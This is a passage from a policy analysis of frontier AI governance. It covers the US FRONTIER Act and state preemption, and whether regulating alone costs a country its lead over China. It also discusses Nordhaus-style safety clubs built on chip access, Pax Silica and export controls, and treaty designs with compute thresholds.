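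The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state law offers. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only after a fresh finding. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

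The power to suspend is for emergencies and would not slow development in ordinary times. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. By contrast, *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that three of the four events a developer must report need not involve any harm. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a reportable loss of control. It did too little damage to justify a suspension by itself, although the Secretary could have argued that it revealed a much greater danger.

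Some details of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) may weaken it. The bill would let officials raise its computing threshold of 10²⁶ but not lower it. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models. The licensed assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an optimistic estimate of the benefits could lead them to accept a great deal of danger. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the many tasks of the new Commerce Department office, including writing the rules, licensing the assessors and reviewing incident reports. Without enough skilled staff, the office would struggle to stop a company that knows far more about its own model.

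As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would replace the ban with floor preemption, which lets stricter state laws stand. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

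### Would one national rule be better?

The usual argument for a single national rule is that fifty different ones would create too much paperwork for companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* is more sceptical, citing a survey that found 276 state laws on AI between 2023 and 2025, only 33 of which regulated how private companies develop or use it.

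Conflicts between state laws on frontier safety are quite small so far. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical incident and the RAISE Act gives it 72 hours, so a company covered by both can meet the shorter deadline. Lockestep1776 objects that this lets New York set the standard for companies based in California. A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so the strictest state can make policy for the whole country. The objection would be much stronger against limits on training than against a reporting deadline. If two states set different waiting periods, for example, the longer one could slow the entire American industry without a vote in Congress.

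Floor preemption carries this risk but makes safety rules more durable. If a later Congress weakened the federal rules, stricter state laws would still apply under a floor, whereas a ceiling would prevent states from filling the gap. Courts would have to decide which laws count as stricter, however. That is easy when comparing a 72-hour deadline with a 15-day one, but hard when one state requires more frequent audits and another requires more thorough ones.

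### Amodei's proposals and the new Congress

Amodei's November essay goes well beyond the FRONTIER Act. Amodei names five elements that he thinks a federal law should contain, and Hot Air summarises them in detail, although it is hostile to him:

- Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block both release and internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
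- Every frontier company would host embedded evaluators, on the model of the officials who supervise banks.
- Developers would observe the 60-to-90-day wait described earlier after training a significantly more capable model, and the agency in charge could extend it.
- An agency would set capability thresholds and the precautions that each requires, and would block models that crossed a threshold without them.

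The last two are limits on development. Amodei prefers blocking models to capping computing power, which would restrict every large training run whether or not the resulting model was dangerous. But an agency that blocks models by capability has to measure capability reliably, which is difficult with the immature tests described earlier. A waiting period requires less judgement, though the agency would still have to decide which models are significantly more capable and what counts as exempt safety work.

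He also wants federal law to serve mainly as a floor. Thezvi agrees, but doubts that risk assessments and audits would do much to constrain a company determined to satisfy only their wording. A critic quoted by Hot Air objects to the plan's scope. He says Anthropic's sample legislation defines frontier models as those that use more than 10²⁵ calculations, about 1% of what today's leading models use. Without an exemption for companies with little revenue, such a threshold could burden many developers far behind the frontier.

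A government could also use a power to block models for political ends. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that officials could target companies whose models produce content the government dislikes. It calls for an objective threshold for harm and a hearing before a judge. These protections would make the rule more durable, because each political party would have less reason to fear how the other might use it, but they would also slow the government down in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders are a reasonable compromise, since officials can act at once but have to defend the decision soon afterwards.

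The November 2026 elections made federal regulation more likely, though still not likely. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted and no Democrats defected, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, so a law with real limits on development would need either his consent or that many Republican votes.

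Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill that would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and another, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. By 4 December, lawmakers had not reached consensus on which proposals should become law, or on preemption, AP reported. Bills not passed by early January, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse with the old Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

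### Does a country that regulates alone fall behind?

Opponents of regulation say that a country that restrains its own developers lets other countries take the lead. Erin Houchin, a Republican who supported the Obernolte and Trahan draft, said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Hot Air cites a stronger form of the argument, that Amodei's law would bind only American laboratories. It notes that a model released in November by the Chinese company Moonshot AI came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one capability index.

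The argument combines two fears, that developers will move abroad and that foreign developers will catch up while those at home obey the law.

There is little evidence that safety laws make developers move. OpenAI warned in 2024 that California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. A milder law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, but this is weak evidence because SB 53 demands so little. Moving would also do little to help a developer escape a law that applies to everyone who sells in the market. The FRONTIER Act covers developers in "interstate or foreign commerce", so it could apply to a Chinese company that does business in the United States, though American officials would struggle to inspect its laboratory or fine it.

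Environmental regulation has a longer record. In a 2017 review of the research, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that countries that moved first on strict environmental rules suffered small losses of trade, jobs and factories, mainly in the most polluting industries. Other factors, such as the quality of local workers and closeness to customers, mattered much more. Frontier developers also depend on scarce skilled staff, so they may be just as reluctant to move. But data centres are easier to place abroad, and a limit on training would give companies a much stronger reason to leave than a reporting duty does.

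Companies can also withdraw their products from a jurisdiction without moving their headquarters. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because its rules were too unpredictable. Such losses can be large. A 2022 study by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Most of those apps came from developers far smaller than frontier laboratories, which can afford to comply.

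### The Brussels effect

The Brussels effect, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named in 2012, occurs when foreign companies cannot afford to leave the European market and find it cheaper to follow the European standard everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Safety testing seems to fit this description well, because a developer that has assessed a model for Europe and fixed a dangerous flaw has little reason to release the flawed version elsewhere.

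The first results for frontier AI are mixed. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, though it must still obey the Act if it offers such models in Europe. But the companies that signed had already published safety frameworks, and it is hard to tell how much of their testing they would have done without the law.

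California's influence inside the United States is easier to trace. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's SB 53, according to the statutory text at Counsel Stack. The draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers does too, according to the Cato Institute. Utah's failed bill borrowed California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. A state that acts early can therefore shape the law elsewhere, although mostly disclosure requirements have spread so far.

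Governments can also loosen their rules to help their own industries compete. The EU had planned to apply its duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026. A change that took effect on 27 July postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU postponed them partly for fear of falling behind and partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. The delay shows that competition can weaken a law, but not that it always will, since the EU did not postpone its duties for general-purpose models.

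### Why regulation need not cost the lead

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Bradford also argues that Europe trails in technology mainly because of its fragmented digital market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and weaker ability to attract foreign talent, rather than because it regulates too much. If she is right, the United States could adopt stricter safety rules without acquiring Europe's other disadvantages. Her argument doesn't prove that regulation is harmless, and Janßen's findings suggest that some European rules did real damage.

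China is perhaps a better example for AI. Its companies have had to register public chatbots before launch since 2023, and their models have still come close to the best American ones. Approval before release therefore does not rule out rapid progress, and it may have little effect on it, since Chinese laboratories can develop a model freely and submit it when it is ready.

Limits on development are different because they are meant to slow progress. Suppose a country's developers normally need six months to build each new generation of models, and a three-month wait stretches this to nine, cutting their pace to two-thirds of what it was. If foreign rivals kept up the old pace, a six-month lead would last 18 months and a two-month lead only six. This is close to the worst case, since developers could do some useful work during the wait, and rivals that learn from the leader would slow down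 too.

According to thezvi, Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He also wants Congress to tighten controls on chip exports. His argument depends heavily on the size of the lead, and a single index on which a Chinese model trails by 0.6 points is not enough to settle that. Disclosure, audits and emergency powers would reduce the lead very little, so fear of China is a poor reason to reject them. It is a much better reason to doubt that one country could keep a strict limit on the speed of AI development for several years.

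## Safety clubs of states

A country that fears losing ground by limiting its own developers could form a safety club with other countries. Members adopt common rules and reserve for themselves a benefit that outsiders want, which gives outsiders a reason to join. By early December 2026, no group of states had combined common safety rules for frontier AI with such a benefit. The United States and its partners control much of what a club could withhold, especially advanced chips, but so far they have used that control mainly to compete with China.

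### What makes a group of states a club

States cannot easily keep the benefits of AI safety to themselves. If ten countries make their developers test models properly, an eleventh becomes safer without doing anything. A club therefore needs a second benefit that its members can deny to outsiders. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) gives four conditions for a successful club: the members share something valuable, each is better off inside after paying its dues, they can exclude or penalise outsiders at low cost to themselves, and no member wants to leave.

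A safety club of states reserves benefits, such as trade and technology, for members that follow its safety rules. A military alliance also reserves its protection for members, but it requires them to help with defence, not to develop AI carefully. A treaty open to all states is not a club if a state that never signs it keeps the same trade and technology as before. A network of regulators whose officials exchange methods and findings is not a club either, because a state outside the network loses very little.

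### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus designed his club for climate change, where a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. In his simplest model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a ton of emissions times its share of the world economy. With ten equal-sized economies, each country sets its price at a tenth of the efficient level.

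Countries can do better by forming a coalition that takes account of the damage to all its members. But large coalitions are unstable because, as Barrett argued, a country can leave and still benefit from most of what the others do. Each new member also raises the carbon price the coalition should charge, which makes leaving more tempting. If all countries are identical, only coalitions of two or three are stable. Ten such countries would split into five pairs, and the carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level.

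Nordhaus proposes that members charge a tariff of a few per cent on everything they import from non-members. He prefers this to a tariff on the carbon emitted in making each product, because many emissions come from activities that involve little trade. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates.

He calculates what the United States would gain or lose if all other high-income countries had joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton and a 4% tariff. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

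| US choice | Climate benefits minus costs | Effect of the tariff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 7.0 | −15.6 | −8.6 |
| Join | −1.2 | 36.7 | 35.5 |

Without the tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off staying out, but with it, the country is $44.1 billion a year better off joining. Most of the change comes from the tariffs that the United States would charge non-members, because in this model a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it. Members therefore have no reason to spare an outsider, whereas abandoning a treaty to punish a deserter hurts everyone who kept to it.

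Nordhaus simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined when the tariff was zero. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 3% was enough to achieve all the potential gains from cooperation. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. With medium tariffs, a club that aimed for $100 produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than one that aimed for $50, because so few regions joined.

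Across the 40 combinations that included a tariff, the average region joined in 68% of cases. Canada joined in 88%, the European Union in 83%, the United States in 70%, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%. These are shares of simulated cases, not forecasts, but they show that a club that requires more of its members needs a larger penalty for outsiders. An AI club would also need a larger penalty if it moved from testing to pacing.

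Nordhaus also assumes in his model that outsiders do not retaliate, and he would amend international trade law to forbid retaliation. This assumption is hard to accept for AI. In October 2025, soon after the United States tightened its export restrictions, China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which chipmakers need. China suspended most of the new controls the following month as part of a truce.

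### A small example with chips

Suppose a state loses 4 points by complying with an AI club's safety rules and gains 1 point from the improvement in its own safety. Adopting the rules without the benefits of membership would leave it 3 points worse off, so it joins only if those benefits are worth more than 3 points.

The benefit of membership in this example is access to advanced chips, which are worth 8 points to a state that has no other source. Let s be the share of this value that the state can get without joining, by making its own chips, smuggling them or renting them abroad. Membership is then worth 8(1 − s), and the state joins if:

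1 + 8(1 − s) > 4

This holds as long as s is below 0.625.

| Share of the value available outside the club (s) | Worth of membership | Net gain from joining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | Joins |
| 0.25 | 6 | 3 | Joins |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | Joins |
| 0.75 | 2 | −1 | Stays out |

If the club also made its members slow down, so that they lost 7 points by complying instead of 4, membership would have to be worth more than 6. The state would then stay out as soon as it could get a quarter of the value elsewhere. A club could therefore keep enough leverage to enforce light testing rules long after it had lost the leverage to enforce pacing.

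Using the leverage also tends to weaken it, because a government that expects to lose its supply of foreign chips has a strong reason to build its own industry, which raises s. Doubts about the other members weaken it too. If a state with no chips of its own believes there is a 50% chance that the others will cut it off even if it complies, the expected value of membership falls from 8 points to 4.

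### What an AI club could withhold

Advanced chips are the most promising benefit a club can offer its members. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain are each carried out by only one to three companies, and that chips become outdated too quickly for a state to rely on a stockpile. But refusing to sell chips to non-members costs the members revenue, whereas Nordhaus's tariff earns them some, so their chipmakers will press for exceptions.

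Members could also quickly stop outsiders from using their best AI models, since most customers reach these models over the internet. However, customers may get around the ban through resellers, and the ban matters little to a country whose own companies offer models that are nearly as good.

Access to a club's markets can be an incentive to join even if the club has no technological lead. A state with excellent chips and models of its own may still want to sell its products in America and Europe. But it is hard to decide which products to exclude, because a car or a medicine may contain no trace of the AI model that helped design it.

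Security information is the worst of the four to withhold. Withholding warnings about software flaws from outsiders does members almost no harm at first, but attackers could take over outsiders' unprotected computers and use them against the members. Withholding safety techniques also works against members, since they want even their rivals to use them.

### Three designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a club based mainly on market access. An International AI Organization would certify states, not companies. A state would qualify by meeting minimum standards, such as licensing frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres, and by showing that it could enforce its laws. Certified states would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states and could also refuse to export chips to those states.

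National regulators would inspect their own companies, so international inspectors would be less likely to learn a laboratory's secrets and pass them on. The organization would monitor companies directly only when a state asked it to, for example because the state was too small to build its own agency. The disadvantage is that members would have to rely on a judgement about a foreign government to know what its companies were doing.

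In a stricter version of the plan, a state would qualify only if it had written the trade restrictions into its own law. Members of an agreement often leave punishing a violator to one another because it takes political effort. Here the restrictions would apply by default, and a government would have to make an effort to avoid imposing them. Trager and colleagues admit that if one important market left, a series of others could follow.

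Aviation is one model for safety clubs. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well states supervise their airlines, and the American aviation regulator can bar airlines based in countries that fall short of its standards. This works partly because the United States can easily do without a small country's airlines. If the United States failed to qualify for an AI club, few members would probably stop importing American AI.

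Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would control hardware, so members wouldn't need to trace AI in products. Members would first give every advanced chip a unique number and record each sale. They would then audit suppliers and build security features into the chips, such as a way to check their location. In the last phase, they would refuse chips to states without certified safety rules.

This agreement could start with very few members, because the essential companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These five could withhold most of the world's advanced chips from the beginning, whereas a small climate club is weak because outsiders can sell their goods elsewhere. Belfield expects that China would probably stay outside at first. He argues that his plan would still treat China better than the current export controls, because it would offer a way to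 earn access. He was writing in 2024 and relied on assessments that smuggling was small and that an independent Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. The agreement will lose its force if smuggling grows or China builds its own supply chain sooner.

The second step of Amodei's September plan, which he calls democratic coordination, is an agreement between companies. It could become a club of states if the companies' governments wrote the agreed limits into law and denied chips to countries without such laws.

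Amodei, however, wants tighter chip controls to preserve the American lead over China while developers slow down. This conflicts with Belfield's purpose, because a club that offers chips as a reward for safety has to supply them once China complies, and doing so would reduce the lead Amodei wants to protect.

### Existing groupings

Governments have already formed or proposed several groups that resemble a safety club in some respects.

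| Grouping | What members accept | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Technical cooperation on testing | A place in joint tests |
| G7 Hiroshima process | A voluntary code for developers | Almost nothing |
| Pax Silica | Cooperation on supply chains | Planned trade benefits and closer cooperation |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Broad cooperation on AI, as proposed | Possibly shared technology and training |

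The network of AI safety institutes connects government testing bodies from the United States, Britain, Japan, the European Union and several other places. They first met in November 2024 and have since tested models together to compare their methods. A country outside the network misses some of what the members learn, but its companies can buy and sell as before.

In October 2023, the G7 countries adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, under a process they had started in Hiroshima that year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, later set up a system for developers to report how they follow the code. Reporting is voluntary, and no G7 country closes its market to a developer that does not report.

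Pax Silica is structured more like a club. The United States launched it with six partners in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026 (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026). Japan and South Korea signed at the start. The European Commission signed for the EU in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Taiwan attended the launch as a guest (NE Global, *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*). Pax Silica therefore involves, to some degree, all five places that Belfield's agreement would need.

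It has also begun to offer benefits to its members. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) describes a planned programme called Pax Pass for partners that ship valuable AI supplies through Panama.

But Pax Silica does not ask its members to adopt safety rules. In June 2026, nearly three dozen countries signed a related declaration committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Signing it may make it harder for a government to justify strict rules for frontier developers. The November declaration on secure AI supply chains, which ten Pax Silica participants signed, proposes a working group on security and resilience, as Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reports. That group might take up the safety of AI models.

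*Pax Silica* (2026), a Workers World article strongly opposed to the initiative, says that a draft State Department letter warns countries against joining both the American coalition and China's rival framework. If Washington adopts this rule, a country's choice of bloc will matter more for membership than how carefully it regulates AI.

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it as open to all countries and emphasised sharing technology with developing ones. These benefits could attract members, but the proposal did not require limits on frontier developers in return.

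### American chip controls as a test

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide system for chip exports. The closest US allies would face few obstacles, most other countries would need licences, and adversaries would get nothing (Internazionale, *Washington sogna un impero tecnologico*, 2026). The Trump administration withdrew the system in May 2025, a few days before it was due to take effect.

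In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let the American chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

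American licensing conditions were only part of the reason for the delay. Turner's newsletter article *Pax Silica*, which relies on Reuters reporting, says the Chinese government was also pressing companies to depend less on foreign chips. The size of the orders suggests Chinese companies wanted the chips. If the account is right, their government was prepared to give up some computing power to become less dependent, so chips would be worth less as a reward than the companies' demand implies.

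The controls have also had gaps. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in data centres outside China, a loophole that the Commerce Department addressed with an interim rule on 16 November 2026. A week later, the department added seven Southeast Asian companies to its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

Control over chip exports seems to give the United States real but unreliable leverage. Between 2022 and 2026, the US government restricted sales, designed a worldwide licensing system, abandoned it, approved large sales to China and then began to tighten the rules again. None of these changes depended on whether the buyer's country regulated frontier AI, so other governments would have little reason to expect that adopting safety rules would secure their supply of chips.

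Congress may soon tighten the controls, as lawmakers want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal described by Lau and colleagues, a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. A permanent ban might help preserve the American lead, but it would remove the chips as an incentive for safety, because China could not earn access by complying.

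### The Basel accord and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Bank regulators faced a similar problem in the 1980s. A bank with little capital of its own could often lend more cheaply than one with more, so a country put its banks at a disadvantage if it was the only one to impose strict rules. In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a common capital standard, which they might also apply to foreign banks operating in New York and London. Japan, whose banks were expanding quickly abroad with little capital, joined them in a broad agreement later that year.

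In July 1988 the twelve countries represented on the Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators, agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Two countries with indispensable markets had started the standard, and their main competitor accepted it. The accord was not legally binding, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted it.

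In return, the accord also let Japan's banks count part of the unrealised gains on their shares as capital. Safety was not the only motive. In a 1998 study, the political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued that American politicians wanted to shift the cost of stricter rules onto foreign banks, especially Japanese ones. The accord also did not stop banks from taking on more risk while meeting the 8% requirement, as many did before the financial crisis of 2008. AI developers could similarly take on more risk while staying within a crude limit on computing power or perplexity.

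The Nuclear Suppliers Group shows that even military rivals can withhold a technology together. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began to negotiate common conditions for nuclear exports. The group now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004. With some exceptions, members sell nuclear materials and reactors to countries that are not recognised nuclear-weapon states only if those countries accept international safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

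Members of the group also try not to undercut one another. If one refuses a sale for fear that the buyer will build a weapon, the others are supposed to consult it before selling the same item. This practice stops a buyer from shopping around for a willing seller, and Trager and colleagues suggest that AI exporters could adopt it.

Powerful members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have bent its rules when it suited them. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not accept safeguards on all its facilities. China has continued to build reactors in Pakistan over other members' objections. An AI club would face similar pressure if a strategically important country wanted chips but not the safety rules.

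The group also requires much less of its leading members than a pacing club would. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up some exports but kept building their own nuclear weapons. In a pacing club, the countries with the best AI companies would have the most to withhold, but they would also give up the most, because they would have to slow those companies down.

### A club without China

A club of American allies would leave out China, the rival that American developers and officials fear most. This would be a much bigger problem for agreements to slow AI development than for testing rules, which barely slow members down. China could catch up while members waited, and the most dangerous model might then come from outside the club.

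Exclusion could also divide the world into two hostile blocs. Chinese officials would have more reason to treat safety rules as an excuse for holding their country back, as the Global Times did when it attacked Amodei's plan. If each bloc then built its own chips, models and technical standards, neither would have much left to withhold from the other.

Supporters of clubs reply that a small club can grow. Trager and colleagues think governments may have to start with a few states to reach an agreement soon, and that a small club may make a broad agreement easier to negotiate. The precedents partly support this. The capital standard spread from two countries to more than 100, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group eventually admitted China.

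In both cases, though, the members were willing to admit their rival. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes Pax Silica as an attempt to build a coalition to compete with China. Such a coalition can add allies, but it could hardly admit China without giving up its purpose. A safety club that hoped to include China would have to base admission on how a state regulates its developers, and let China have the chips if it qualified.

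It would also have to make the offer fairly soon. In the example above, the state stops wanting to join once it can get five-eighths of the chips' value elsewhere, and China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. Access to American and European markets may stay valuable for longer, since better Chinese chips would not replace foreign customers.

Even if China stayed out, a club could reduce leakage, which is the movement of restricted work to places that a rule does not reach. American developers are building large data centres in the Gulf, for example, and could train models there if the rules at home became too strict. They would gain much less by doing so if Gulf states had to apply the same rules to get the chips.

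## International treaties and the US–China channel

A safety club can start without China, but an agreement to slow AI development would not last long without it, because nearly all frontier developers are based in the United States or China. A treaty could require both governments to restrain their own companies, but no treaty does so yet. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had agreed to limit development.

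### What a treaty adds and what it needs

A treaty creates a duty that one state owes to others. China would have no right to object if Congress repealed a law that slowed American developers, but if the United States broke a treaty, the other parties could demand that it comply. After a serious breach, international law would let them suspend their own obligations. This threat of suspension matters most because no court can force a great power to comply. Each government would restrain its developers on condition that the other did too, much like the players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

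A treaty can also give foreign inspectors the right to enter a facility. Without a treaty, a state may normally refuse them, and its refusal doesn't prove that it is hiding anything. Once it has promised to admit them, turning them away is itself a violation, which the other parties can see even if they never learn what was inside.

Negotiators have to agree on a text, and then each state has to ratify it and write its limits into domestic law. In the United States, ratification requires the president's support and the votes of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president can also make an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it, also without the Senate. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

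Most treaties have an exit clause, because governments are more willing to join one they can leave. The length of the notice period would matter a great deal for a pacing treaty, because a state could use three months' notice to gather chips and staff for a large training run. The other members would need to be able to restart their own work just as quickly.

### Three designs

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional safety treaty in March 2025, under which a developer would have to stop only if auditors found its model too dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a much stricter draft agreement, which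 would stop large training runs altogether.

| | Council of Europe convention | Conditional safety treaty | Agreement against superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Catch dangerous models during development | Prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely |
| What triggers the main duties | A possible effect on those rights and institutions | Training above a computing threshold | Training above 10²² calculations, with a ban above 10²⁴ |
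| Who can stop a training run | Nobody under the convention | A network of AI safety institutes | The ban applies automatically |
| Status | Open for signature since 2024 | Proposal | Draft |

### The Council of Europe's convention

The convention covers AI systems throughout their life cycle if they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party must apply the convention's principles to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, a party can either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures", so it has a lot of freedom in how it treats frontier developers.

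The convention has broad exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. Developers train a frontier model and use it for their own research before giving anyone else access, so this exemption covers most of the activity that a pacing agreement would need to restrict. Parties must consider whether to ban or suspend particular uses of AI, but each decides for itself. They report to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors.

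The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature, and Canada and Japan signed later. China has not signed. The convention takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. No signatory had ratified it a year after it opened.

The convention is therefore a good example of Barrett's broad and shallow treaty. It could still be useful, because parties to a framework convention can add stricter protocols later. But a protocol on frontier development would have to cover the research and defence work that the convention leaves out.

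### A treaty that depends on thresholds

The conditional treaty would place duties only on developers that use more than a set amount of computing to train a model. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's protection against theft, and how the company is run. If they found the risk unacceptable, the network of government safety institutes could pause development.

Compute thresholds suit a treaty because training needs chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain and much easier to count than ideas. But researchers disagree widely about where to set them. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a 10,000-fold difference, while American laws and bills mostly use 10²⁶.

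The right threshold also changes over time. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the computing needed for a language model of a given quality had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could stay below a fixed threshold while training a model that would originally have needed eight times as much computing. The researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose that states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, and others want a review every couple of months. The treaty would not keep up if every change had to be ratified.

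A conditional treaty is easier to sign than a ban. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated can expect its developers to pass the audits and lose little, while a worried government gets a way to stop a dangerous model. But this advantage depends on both governments trusting the audits.

According to Scholefield and colleagues, the researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails tests of difficult biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes will not necessarily help an amateur build a biological weapon. Righetti would look for evidence that could persuade a sceptical official, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts get further with the model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models are safe.

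A treaty's text would have to specify whether the institutes must prove that a model is dangerous or developers must prove that it is safe. With today's tests, the institutes could rarely prove enough danger to stop anything. If the burden fell on developers instead, hardly any frontier model would pass, and the conditional treaty would work much like a ban.

Some proposals combine several thresholds. The researcher Tolga Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models using more than 10²³ calculations, and would prohibit everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵. A joint laboratory would give members a share in the most advanced models, so they would have less reason to race for them. It would also require rival governments to pool their best technology in one place.

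### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that building superintelligence with current methods would probably lead to human extinction. They propose stopping progress towards it until the safety problems are solved, potentially for decades, while people keep using existing AI. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, which could later add other members.

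The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban would cover models well below the current frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times the permitted amount. If today's leading models use about 10²⁷ calculations, as the critic quoted by Hot Air implied, they exceed the limit a thousandfold. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model needs, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

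The treaty would bar anyone from keeping more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, a hidden cluster of that size could reach 10²² calculations, the level at which the treaty requires monitoring, in about a week. It would need about two years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which the ban begins, unless somebody linked several clusters together.

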